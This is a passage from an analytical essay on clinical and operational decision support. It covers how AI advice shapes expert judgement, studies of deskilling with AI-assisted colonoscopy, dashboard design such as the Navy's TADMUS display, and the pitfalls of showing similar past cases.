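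Advice can also suggest a type of situation before the expert has recognised one. A plausible mechanism is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it. Suppose we ask some people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and others whether it costs more or less than $30,000, then ask everyone to estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein would expect the two groups' estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the anchors. The high number makes people think of Mercedes and BMWs, and the low one makes them think of Volkswagens. They then average the prices of the cars they have thought of, and confidently deny that the first question influenced them.

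A displayed risk of 5% could work in the same way, by bringing to mind harmless explanations for a fast pulse. The nurse would still examine the evidence, but would focus on the reassuring parts. This would explain why the Ohio State participants did not reliably notice bad predictions, and why highlighting contradictory data helped so little. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

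In Klein's model, people can often recover from a wrong first impression because it comes with expectations that events can contradict. The commander changed his mind because he had expected his crews to get above the fire. A bare risk score gives the user no such expectation. If a display shows a 5% risk for a patient, almost nothing that happens in the next hour will clearly contradict it. Adding what should happen if the assessment is right, such as "pulse should fall below 100 within an hour of fluids", might help. This is an inference from the model, and a hospital would have to test it.

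### Showing advice at once or asking for a judgement first

One precaution is to ask users for their own judgement before showing them the advice. Psychologists call techniques like this cognitive forcing, because they make people think when they might otherwise accept an answer. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying these techniques as a way to protect doctors' skills.

A user who makes a judgement before seeing the machine's advice has an answer to defend, whether it is right or wrong. Participants in von Felten and colleagues' diagnosis experiment always answered first. With the model trained on balanced data, they still gave up 42% of their correct answers when the model was wrong, and switched only 55% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right. Answering first therefore didn't stop bad advice from misleading them, and they often didn't follow good advice.

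We can work out what such rates do to accuracy. Let h be the chance that the person is right alone, and a the chance that the advice is right. Let g be the share of good advice that people adopt when they were wrong, and w the share of bad advice that they adopt when they were right. If the person and the machine err independently, the final accuracy is

h + (1 − h) × a × g − h × (1 − a) × w.

The middle term measures the errors that advice corrects, and the last term measures the errors it introduces. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and a tool is right 80% of the time. If the person adopts 55% of the good advice (g) and 42% of the bad (w), their accuracy rises to 77%, still below the tool's. The benefit of combining the two depends on how well the person tells good advice from bad. If the same person adopted 80% of the good advice and only 20% of the bad, the result would be 86%,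 better than either alone. If g and w are equal, the formula reduces to h + g × (a − h), and the result can never beat the better of the two.

By asking first and recording both judgements, a hospital can also calculate all four quantities in the formula for its own staff. If the advice is on the screen from the start, the hospital can't know what the nurse would have thought without it.

The Ohio State experiment and the one by von Felten and colleagues tested different people on different tasks, so comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of timing alone. The Ohio State participants saw the prediction from the start, but that may not be why they made errors.

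The effect on learning may be a stronger reason to delay advice. Studies reviewed by He and colleagues suggest that people learn less when help arrives before they have tried to understand a problem. People who received complete answers from AI tended to do worse once they no longer had it, while those who received hints were less affected.

Asking first can also have drawbacks, because it may take extra time and it makes the tool's mistakes more visible. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes led people to rely on it too little afterwards. A user who catches a few errors in the first week could later reject good advice.

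Most monitoring tools have to send the alert immediately, because its purpose is to draw attention to a patient whom nobody is looking at. But they could hold back the percentage or suggested diagnosis until the nurse has examined the patient and entered a first impression. This delay seems worth trying when the response is a bedside check, but unwise when a patient has stopped breathing.

### Who gains from advice

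According to the formula, novices gain more than experts from the same tool if g and w are the same for both. The person who was right 70% of the time rose to 77%, but a person who is right 90% of the time would fall to 87%, because the expert has fewer errors for the tool to correct and more correct answers to abandon. In practice, experts may be better at spotting bad advice, which would lower their w.

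Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the seven doctors who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Among the six with more experience, it went from 28.3% to 26.7%, not a significant change.

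Individual doctors' results varied a lot around the averages. One inexperienced doctor's rate rose from 28.6% to 42.7%, while another's barely changed, from 22.0% to 23.2%. One experienced doctor's rate rose from 14.3% to 22.0%, and another's fell from 28.6% to 20.5%. Many of the doctors did around 100 colonoscopies per phase, so changes of six or seven points could easily be chance. The inexperienced doctors had a higher rate than the experienced doctors before they used AI, possibly because they searched more carefully or overestimated the size of polyps, which doctors judged by eye.

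Low skill and little experience may predict different responses to AI. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* reports how often trainees and doctors of differing skill found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Trainees found them in 27.2% of colonoscopies without AI and 51.5% with it. Doctors with low detection rates barely improved (19.3% without AI and 20% with it). Those with high rates improved more (39.2% without and 45.8% with), although that difference was not statistically significant. Each detection group had only two doctors, so the comparison between them is at most suggestive.

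But the hint makes sense, because the software can mark only what the camera shows. A doctor who withdraws the camera hastily, or doesn't look behind the folds of the bowel, will show it fewer polyps. Advice of this kind helps people who search well but fail to recognise what is on the screen much more than it helps people who search poorly.

Doctors who start at similar levels can also benefit by different amounts. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* compared three non-specialists at a rural hospital before and after it introduced AI. One surgeon's adenoma detection rate rose from 31.2% to 40.1%, while the other surgeon's rose from 28.3% to 30.4%. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, so something other than the AI may have changed. A hospital would still be wise to measure each person's results instead of assuming that a tool helps all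 its juniors and none of its seniors.

### Whether people lose their skills

If advice replaces part of the search, people may get worse at searching without it. Wang and Baiocchi use the term "skilling effect" for the effect, positive or negative, of losing a tool after using it.

The most widely discussed evidence of a loss comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, which introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, doctors worked with or without AI at random, depending on the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for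 patients' age and sex made little difference.

The study is observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from a waiting list may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, and busier doctors may have hurried. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which is also what we would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

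After the introduction of AI, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies that used it. That is better than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but lower than the 28.4% before anyone had AI. Perhaps the doctors' skills declined so much that the software couldn't make up for it. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case the fall in the unaided rate is partly due to the patients rather than a loss of skill. The study doesn't rule out either explanation. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was practically the same before and after AI was introduced.

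Later studies have not found a similar decline. A hospital in Yokohama put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, so its doctors also alternated between working with and without it. Kudo, Ide and colleagues analysed 4,712 matched patients in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) and found that unaided detection had not declined. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved, and those with low rates stayed about the same. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a small loss of skill.

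In the Norwegian trial, Pedersen and colleagues took the AI away altogether. The experienced doctors' polyp detection rate was 28.3% before they used it and 27.2% afterwards. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors. The three with the lowest starting rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. On average, then, using the AI had no lasting effect on their detection rates.

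This result doesn't rule out a decline among the experienced doctors. The confidence interval for their odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen to about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the one in Poland.

The trials also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the danger would be greatest just after the software breaks down, when doctors used to it suddenly have to work without it.

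### Learning from the machine

AI can also be used for teaching. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital who were new to diagnosing lung cancer from CT scans. All attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. In some workshops, the trainees saw an AI system's outline of the suspicious nodule, its probability of cancer and seven measurements. The trainees then judged 30 new scans, half of which showed cancer. The AI classified 25 of the 30 correctly.

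The first experiment randomly assigned 336 trainees to have AI in the workshop, during the test, both or neither.

| AI in the workshop | AI during the test | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |

Using AI in the workshop improved later unaided diagnosis by 3.2 percentage points, or about one more correct diagnosis in every 30 scans. The gain is small, but ten cases is very little training. The AI alone scored 83.3%, higher than any of the groups.

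Trainees who had AI only during the test (third row) missed about 29% of the cancers, compared with 21% for those who never had it. This serious problem doesn't show in the accuracy figures, because the same trainees raised far fewer false alarms and so were more accurate overall. By my calculation from the published rates, they missed about 1.2 more cancers per 30 scans and raised about 3.5 fewer false alarms, so the AI did more harm than good if a missed cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Trainees who had AI in both phases avoided this problem.

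He and colleagues conclude that the workshop taught trainees when to trust the AI, but their figures support only half of this. The training made trainees better at accepting good advice but not at rejecting bad advice. When the AI was right, trainees who had seen it in the workshop went against it 16% of the time, compared with 23% for the others. When it was wrong, the two groups went against it equally often, about two-thirds of the time. The researchers found an improvement in rejecting bad advice when they counted the AI as diagnosing cancer only at a probability of 95% or more. But under that rule, a trainee who saw a probability of 80% and diagnosed cancer would count as having overruled the AI.

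The second experiment, with another 240 trainees, produced a larger effect. Trainees who had AI for the first 15 scans and then lost it were right 87.7% of the time on the remaining 15, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had AI. They had learned from using the tool, even though it gave complete answers at once. The scan stayed visible beside the answer, so they had much more to study than someone whose chatbot writes a whole essay. He and colleagues think trainees learned because of this and because prizes for the best performers encouraged them to study both the scan and the answer.

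In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the AI gave the trainees immediate feedback on every scan, which a doctor normally waits months or years to get. The feedback was wrong for one scan in six, but it was evidently accurate enough for beginners. It might not be for experts, who have more to unlearn from a wrong answer. The trainees were tested soon after training, so the experiments can't show whether the gain lasts or whether years of relying on the tool would reverse it.

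Learning from the same machine may also make people's mistakes more alike. If three people are each right with probability p and err independently, a majority vote is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. He and colleagues compared this kind of benchmark with the votes of simulated three-person committees. Without any AI, the committees were right 70.5% of the time, 5.1 points below the benchmark. With AI only in the workshop, they were right 73.3% of the time, but this was 6.4 points below the benchmark. With AI only during the test, the gap was 2.3 points. A doctor who asks a colleague trained on the same tool for a second opinion may therefore get a better but slightly less independent opinion than before.

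## Designing dashboards for monitoring and situation assessment

Klein's fire commanders could see the fire itself, but someone who monitors patients or aircraft from a distance has only a screen. A good dashboard lets that person form their own view of the situation before anything crosses an alert threshold.

A charge nurse with a dashboard for 20 patients needs to notice when a patient changes, see whether the change is part of a trend, compare patients, decide whom to visit first, and find out why the software ranked someone as urgent. A layout that helps with one of these tasks can make another harder.

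Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer 14 rules of thumb for displays that people and machines use together. They drew the rules from 120 articles and revised them after 21 practitioners used them to evaluate real designs. They acknowledge that the rules still need testing, so it is best to treat them as informed suggestions. Some experiments are relevant to the same design choices.

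### Noticing change and seeing trends

A heart rate of 110 is more worrying in a patient who was at 70 an hour ago than in one who has been at 108 all day. If the display shows only the current number, the nurse has to remember the earlier one. A line chart of recent readings lets her see both. The chart is more useful if it also shows the patient's usual heart rate, because a normal range can mislead. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of a marathon runner whose resting heart rate is low enough to set off alerts in many hospitals, although it is normal for the runner.

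However, a screen full of lines makes it harder to pick out the current values. Purdue, Bertini and Tory (2026), in *The Now and Then*, tested ways to show both current values and recent history. They asked people online to imagine monitoring 16 factory machines, each with a small line chart of its last 15 readings. In some versions, the label for the latest reading was larger for higher values. It appeared either at the end of the line or in the corner of the chart.

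The 49 people in the first experiment took about ten seconds to find the machine with the highest current output on plain charts. They were 28% faster when a label of varying size sat at the end of the line, and 23% faster when it sat in the corner. But the corner label made them 19% slower at finding machines with rising output, while the label at the end of the line caused no significant delay.

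The same label at the end of the line made people only about 13% faster at finding the lowest value, perhaps because a low value had a small label. On a ward, this design would make the number least visible for the patient with dangerously low blood pressure. A designer could instead make the label grow with the value's distance from the normal range, although the experiment did not test this.

The second experiment, with 47 people, added an acceptable range. Some charts marked it with a grey band, while others coloured the points outside it. With plain charts and a band, people took about 16 seconds to find the machines currently out of range. Colour alone made them 11% faster, and colour with labels of varying size made them 32% to 34% faster. The bands also caused more errors when people judged which machines had spent the most time out of range. They often chose the machine with the longest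 single spell and overlooked one whose shorter spells added up to more.

The participants were members of the public who looked at still images and had no other task. Nurses use screens that keep updating, where colour often already signals an alert. The results are a good reason to try coloured points and larger labels, but a hospital can't assume that its staff would save the same few seconds.

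### Comparing cases and combining variables

Small charts in a grid make cases easy to compare if all the charts use the same scale. If the software stretches each chart to fit its own data, a trivial change in one patient's blood pressure can look as large as a severe drop in another's. However, a common scale can make a small but important change in one patient hard to see. Adding charts can also reduce accuracy. Purdue and colleagues cite an experiment by Hosseinpour and colleagues in which accuracy fell steadily as the number of charts grew.

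A display can also combine several variables into one shape. For example, it could plot five vital signs as the corners of a pentagon, scaled so that the pentagon is regular when all five are normal. If blood pressure falls while the pulse rises, the pentagon becomes lopsided, and the nurse can see this without reading five numbers. Jalaeian and colleagues call this an emergent pattern, a pattern that appears only when people see the parts together. They recommend arranging data so that unexpected events also look different from normal ones, even if the user can't yet tell what is wrong.

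Some experimental evidence supports combined displays. Noah and colleagues, cited by Purdue and colleagues, compared three ways to show the status of many monitored items: separate gauges, a grid of small panels, and a surface chart that joined all the items in one view. The surface chart helped people detect change, presumably because a bump in a familiar surface stands out. Purdue and colleagues suggest using such an overview alongside small charts, since people also need to look up individual cases.

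A combined shape can also hide a problem. It doesn't change if the problem is in a variable that the designer left out, and two different illnesses may distort it in much the same way, so users still need the numbers.

### Ranking urgency

A ranked list shows people where to start, unlike a grid of equal charts. Its main weakness is that cases below the bottom of the screen are easy to forget. Suppose one patient on a ward of 84 is about to deteriorate, and the dashboard ranks everyone by a score about as good as the Epic Deterioration Index, with a d' of 1.4. If the scores follow the bell curves described earlier and the screen shows ten rows, this patient has about a 58% chance of appearing on it. With 18 rows, the chance rises to about 72%.

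The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University uses a ranked list to check up to five million public-health data points a day, such as hospital admissions by county, for outbreaks and reporting errors. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the group first tried alerts, but there were tens of thousands a day. When few alerts looked interesting, reviewers couldn't tell whether it was a calm day or the thresholds were wrong. They went back to browsing the data by hand, often guided by the news, and missed events in small regions and in indicators that the screen didn't show first.

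The new system scores each data point by how far it departs from the model's prediction. Reviewers work down the list for as long as they think it worthwhile. They can filter the list and open any row to see the data in context, including neighbouring regions. A map and a summary by indicator show where high scores are concentrated, so a reviewer may spot a troubled region without scrolling to its row.

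In a three-month evaluation, reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute as they had when browsing by hand. They recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before. This is described in the abstract as a comparison with alert-based methods, but the reviewers had already abandoned statistical alerts by then. They were about five times as fast as with an earlier version that showed only plain charts of the top-ranked data. Some of the gain probably came from easier record-keeping, since one reviewer had previously spent much of the time scrolling, sorting and documenting.

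Joshi and colleagues did not measure how many important events the reviewers missed. The recorded events seem sound, since reviewers made no corrections during the evaluation and a later check found that the broader patterns they reported matched notable public-health events. But a reviewer can quickly record 49 real events and still miss the most important one if it is in row 300. Only three people reviewed the data, and the team that built the system also evaluated it. A group with a similar list could have someone check a random sample of low-ranked rows to estimate what it is missing.

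A ranked list also steers people, even without interrupting them. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by assertiveness, from showing data neutrally, through highlighting, recommending and interrupting the user, to taking control. They count any tool that filters data or draws an inference as at least moderately assertive, and recommend using no more assertiveness than necessary because a more assertive display does more harm when it is wrong.

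### Finding the evidence behind a ranking

People who can't see why an AI system reached its conclusions may end up checking all of them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the tests one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they understood the system's strengths and weaknesses and could look for errors where they were likely.

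On a hospital dashboard, nurses should be able to open a patient's row and see which measurements raised the risk score. But a list of reasons can make a high score more convincing even when the score is wrong. Jalaeian and colleagues therefore recommend also showing what might be wrong with the score, including what information the system lacks. For example, if a low risk score relies on vital signs from six hours ago, the display should show their age beside the score.

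Good evidence may not be enough to counter a bold conclusion displayed beside it. In the Ohio State experiment, highlighting data that contradicted a misleading percentage did little to help nurses. A US Navy display from the 1990s gave more space to the evidence.

### The Navy's TADMUS display

In 1987 the commander of the USS Stark held fire against an approaching aircraft that he believed was harmless, and sailors died when it attacked. In 1988 the commander of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that he believed was a threat, killing everyone on board. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes how these opposite mistakes led to a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS).

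Most readings are ambiguous. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat, and one below 10,000 feet is more likely to be, but many fly in between. If an aircraft slows down at low altitude, the pilot may be aiming a weapon or may have an innocent reason. With complete information, officers would judge each aircraft on about 12 variables, and they may have to judge several at once. Changes in the readings over time are often more informative than any single value.

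*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) builds on a field analysis of how naval officers assess tactical situations. In 87% of the information transactions, officers matched features of the situation to past experience, much as Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes. In 12%, they constructed a story to explain what they saw.

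Simulator tests showed where the existing displays failed to support experienced officers. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033 (a track is an aircraft or vessel that the ship's sensors are following). They remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and some kept their first assessment of a track whatever happened next. The new display was for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who decide whether to fire. The designers chose to present existing data more clearly and leave the decision to these two officers.

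Three modules did most of this work:

- The **track profile** plots an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replays its path when an officer selects it. It also draws the reach of the aircraft's weapons and of the ship's own. In one picture, the officer can see whether the aircraft is descending towards the ship and whether either could hit the other.
- The **response manager** sits directly below and uses the same distance scale. Each planned action, such as jamming the aircraft's radar, has a bar that shows the distances at which it would be effective. A pointer moves along the scale as the aircraft approaches, and colours show which actions the team has already taken.
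- The **basis for assessment** lists the evidence for and against the system's view that a track is a threat, along with missing information and the assumptions behind that view. If the assessment assumes that an aircraft is armed, for example, the commander could send a friendly aircraft to look.

The first two modules help users recognize situations quickly, and the third is for situations that don't fit a familiar pattern. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison contrast status displays, which show what is happening, with command displays, which only tell the user what to do. The response manager does both, since its pointer shows why an action is due. During testing, one commanding officer heard his colleague order a warning to an aircraft, looked at the aircraft's track history and saw the reason without asking.

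A fourth module, the comparison to norms, was less successful. It used coloured squares to show how well a track's features matched templates for threats and non-threats. The officers disliked it and didn't use it as intended, even though it seemed ideal for people who rely on matching features, so the designers dropped it from the next version. The officers may have disliked it because the squares gave them the result of a match, when they wanted to see the pattern and match it themselves. They did like that they could point at a square and read the data behind it.

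### How the Navy display performed

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the display, which still included the unpopular module, with eight expert teams. Each team went through four simulated peacekeeping missions in which many tracks appeared in a short time and the intent behind some was unclear. The teams had their usual systems in every mission and the display as well in two of them. The researchers balanced the order of the missions and conditions.

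At set times, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the display identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the missions. There was no clear difference late in the missions, perhaps because the threats had become obvious by then. Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. These results are encouraging because a commander who recognises a threat early has more ways to respond.

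Other results were weaker. The researchers had expected better-informed teams to delay provocative actions, such as warning an aircraft or illuminating it with radar, but the display did not change how many tracks they warned or illuminated. Some experts argued that this was a poor measure, because a commander may have good reasons not to provoke an ambiguous aircraft. If they are right, we can conclude little from this result about whether the display helped.

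The abstract also reports significantly fewer communications to clarify the situation, but the detailed results show no difference in clarification as a whole, which made up about a fifth of all communications. Teams did exchange less sensor data aloud, and their requests for clarification were less often about speed, altitude or identity.

Because the study had only eight teams, any conclusions from it should be cautious. Its t-tests on communications have 15 degrees of freedom, which suggests that the analysis treated two comparisons from each team as 16 independent ones. Results from the same team tend to be alike, so the evidence from these tests is probably weaker than it looks.

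Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test the modules separately, so the benefit may have come from the track profile, the response manager or clearer labels on the same data. Observers who checked once a minute found officers looking at the display 66% of the time, mostly at the modules for quick decisions. The officers said the basis for assessment module helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. Neither finding shows which modules improved their decisions.

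In response to the officers' requests, the designers lengthened the next version's priority list from 10 tracks to 18 and joined the modules to the map, which had been on a separate screen. They also showed how many minutes old an alert was instead of the time it had occurred, so officers did not have to calculate its age. The officers had also asked to be able to overrule the system's priorities and threat assessments. This makes sense for people who reason in steps, because a wrong priority at the start can cause errors in every later step.

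### Asking a chatbot instead

Users can also get the data behind a dashboard by asking a language model for it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared dashboards and chatbots in a study of 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. About half used a dashboard, and the others used a chatbot with access to the same invented factory data, including machine readings, alerts and maintenance records. All completed three tasks of increasing difficulty, the easiest of which was to find the day with the lowest consumption.

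| Task | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 seconds | 118 seconds | 93% | 86% |
| Medium | 209 seconds | 181 seconds | 87% | 83% |
| Hard | 380 seconds | 339 seconds | 47% | 50% |

The chatbot was clearly faster only on the easy task, and neither tool was reliably more accurate across the tasks. Compared with the other tool, the chatbot became significantly slower and less accurate between the easy task and the hard one. Managers found the work less demanding with the chatbot, but the difference was less than half as large on the hard task as on the easy one.

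Figliè and colleagues suggest that the harder tasks required people to compare several facts, which is easier when all of them stay visible. In a chat, earlier answers scroll out of view, and the user has to remember them or ask again. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the dashboard may have caught up partly because people had learned to use it.

The chatbot used GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those available now. A current model might well solve the hard task outright, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how a new chatbot would perform. People would still need a way to check its answer. The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's, but they were more willing to rely on the chatbot after verifying its information with another tool.

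The experiment also gave people questions to answer, whereas someone monitoring a ward or a factory often doesn't know there is a question to ask. Even Penda Health's clinicians often went without advice when they had to press a button for it. A chatbot that responds only to questions can't replace a display that shows a patient's blood pressure falling. It could help once a nurse has noticed the fall and wants to know when it began or which drugs the patient has received, with the chart still open beside the answer so she can check it.

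## Showing similar past cases beside the current one

On a similar-case display, a nurse whose patient has a fast pulse and falling blood pressure might see five earlier patients with similar readings, three of whom went to intensive care. *Mind the gap*, a 2026 review of image retrieval in radiology, reports that developers hope such displays will give doctors precedents for rare or complex conditions and serve as teaching files for trainees. Experienced staff may need these displays less, since Klein's fire commanders rarely recalled particular fires and relied instead on a sense of what is typical.

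### How the software finds similar cases

The software turns each case into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The numbers may be readings such as pulse and temperature, or features that a neural network has learned to extract from an image. It then measures how close the vectors are. One common measure is Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to many dimensions:

distance = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …]

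If similarity is measured by the distance between two cases' readings, the readings need comparable scales. Otherwise a difference of 20 beats per minute in pulse would outweigh a difference of 2 °C in temperature, which may matter more. Another measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors representing the two cases, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

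Some systems search the whole library of past cases for the ones closest to the new case, called nearest neighbours. Others compare the new case only with prototypes, a small set of past cases that the system selected during training to represent each type.

Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, used prototypes to classify electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Intensive care units use EEGs to look for seizures and for seizure-like patterns that may also harm the brain. The system sorts each 50-second recording into one of six classes: seizure, four seizure-like patterns, and "other". It converts the recording into 1,275 numbers and calculates its cosine similarity to each prototype. It then multiplies the similarity by the prototype's affinity, a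 learned weight for how strongly the prototype counts towards a class. The published example shows three prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity | Affinity | Score (similarity × affinity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.911 | 0.430 | 0.392 |
| B | 0.900 | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| C | 0.760 | 0.548 | 0.417 |

The system adds up the scores for each class and converts the totals into probabilities. Prototype C looks least like the new recording but contributes most to the score, so a doctor who studied only the closest match would misjudge what drove the prediction.

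The screen also shows how experts voted on each prototype, which is useful because two experts agreed on only 52% of recordings on average. The label beside a past EEG is a majority opinion, unlike a death or a transfer to intensive care, which the hospital can record directly.

### Cases that produce the prediction and cases added afterwards

The prototypes in this system are part of the calculation, so they show how it reached its answer. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, goes further by calculating the prediction directly from the labels of past cases. Its model detects brief spikes associated with epilepsy. Each past recording's label is the share of eight experts who saw a spike in it. The model finds the ten most similar recordings among 12,411 and averages their labels, a calculation anyone can check. If the ten labels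 average 0.7, the prediction is 70%.

In many other displays, a model makes its prediction by a different method, and a separate search then finds past cases that resemble the current one. The two kinds of display can look the same on screen, but cases added afterwards may have had little to do with the prediction.

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, imagine a fraud model whose first rule splits payments at $10,000. Payments of $9,990 and $10,010 may be almost identical, yet the model can treat them completely differently. They therefore tried measuring similarity by how much each feature of a payment raised or lowered its fraud score. Two payments count as similar if the same features raised both scores. In tests on four datasets, this usually retrieved more useful cases than comparing the raw features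 did.

### The base rate of the library

Similar past cases can make a patient's risk look higher than it is if the library overrepresents patients who deteriorated. A developer may have included equal numbers of patients who deteriorated and patients who didn't, so that the library would contain enough of the rarer kind. Suppose a display retrieves the five past patients most like the current one, and four of them deteriorated. If only 2% of patients on the ward deteriorate, the current patient's risk is much lower than the 80% a reader would naturally infer.

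The library holds one stable patient for each patient who deteriorated, while the ward has 49. The single stable neighbour therefore stands for 49 stable patients on the ward. The right comparison is 4 to 49, which gives a probability of 4/53, or about 7.5%. In general:

true odds = odds among the neighbours × (odds on the ward ÷ odds in the library)

This is Elkan's correction for a model trained on rebalanced data. It again assumes that only the mix of patients is wrong. A risk of 7.5% is still nearly four times the ward's average, so the neighbours are informative.

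Five cases are also too few for a reliable estimate. If four of five neighbours deteriorated, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying share runs from 28% to 99%. After the correction, it runs from about 1% to 80%. If all five had deteriorated, the formula would give a risk of 100% whatever the base rate.

A library with the natural mix of patients needs no correction, but it may contain few events to show. If the current patient's risk is 7.5%, five neighbours from such a library would include no deterioration about two-thirds of the time. Similarly, in the EEG data, only 31% of a seizure's ten nearest neighbours were also seizures, even with Barnett and colleagues' system.

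Base rates also vary between hospitals. The "other" class made up 22% of the recordings from Massachusetts General Hospital, which supplied the training data, but 60% of those from Brigham and Women's Hospital, where the team tested the system again. A library of past cases from Massachusetts General would make seizure-like patterns look too common at Brigham and Women's.

### Other faults in the selection

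A tool may match cases on features that don't matter, or leave out ones that do. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, discusses an explanation given to a driver that compares her with a past customer of the same insurer on age, mileage and how often they drove at night. The two may match on all of these and still differ in how much they drink. The software can't take drinking into account if the insurer never recorded it. Even with a complete record, the user may not be able to tell what made two cases similar. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians using their system have to guess which qualities of the EEG counted most.

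Some past cases have no reliable outcome. In money laundering, a bank often never finds out whether a suspicious payment was criminal. Weerts and colleagues recommend giving unverified cases a different colour. Counting them all as innocent would make the current payment look safer than it is. Weerts and colleagues also suggest a filter to remove old cases, because fraudsters change their methods.

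Even correctly recorded outcomes can mislead doctors, because they depend on the treatment each patient received. Suppose 50% of patients with a certain pattern of vital signs deteriorate without antibiotics and 10% deteriorate with them. If 90% of the past patients received antibiotics, only 14% would have deteriorated overall. A doctor who saw that figure might decide that the current patient could do without antibiotics, when the risk without them is 50%. The display should at least show what treatment each past patient received. Comparing treated with untreated patients can still mislead, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients.

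A case library that grows through use can also preserve mistakes. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnosis system for clinics with few resources. The system saves cases that clinicians have reviewed and retrieves them when a similar patient arrives. If a clinician confirms a wrong diagnosis, the system could later present it as a precedent. The system runs its safety checks before it searches the library, so a saved case can't bypass them. *Aletheia* also cautions against using the saved corrections as training data, since cases from one clinic are not a representative sample and no outside reviewer has audited them.

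### Experiments with clinicians

The EEG system produced one of the largest improvements. Barnett and colleagues recruited eight people who were not EEG experts, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with AI and once without. The order of the two sessions was random. All eight did better with AI, and average accuracy was 71% with it and 47% without. With AI, they still recognised only 65% of seizures, compared with 45% without it.

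We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the similar cases, because participants with AI saw both the most similar prototype and a bar chart of the system's predictions for the current recording. Someone who ignored the prototype and copied the tallest bar might have improved just as much. A group that saw only the bar chart would have helped separate the two effects.

The recordings were also easier and more evenly mixed than those on a ward, because the researchers chose ones that experts largely agreed on and included equal numbers from each of the six classes. Five of the 13 people they invited did not complete both stages.

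Two studies of image retrieval also found improvements, but each tested very few readers. *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) tested a system that shows pathologists the five past slides most like the current one. When four pathologists graded liver cancers, their mean accuracy rose from 51% to 81%. One junior pathologist improved from 48% to 92%, and a mid-career colleague from 56% to 72%. The effect on accuracy varied between tasks and pathologists, but confidence rose for every pathologist on every task.

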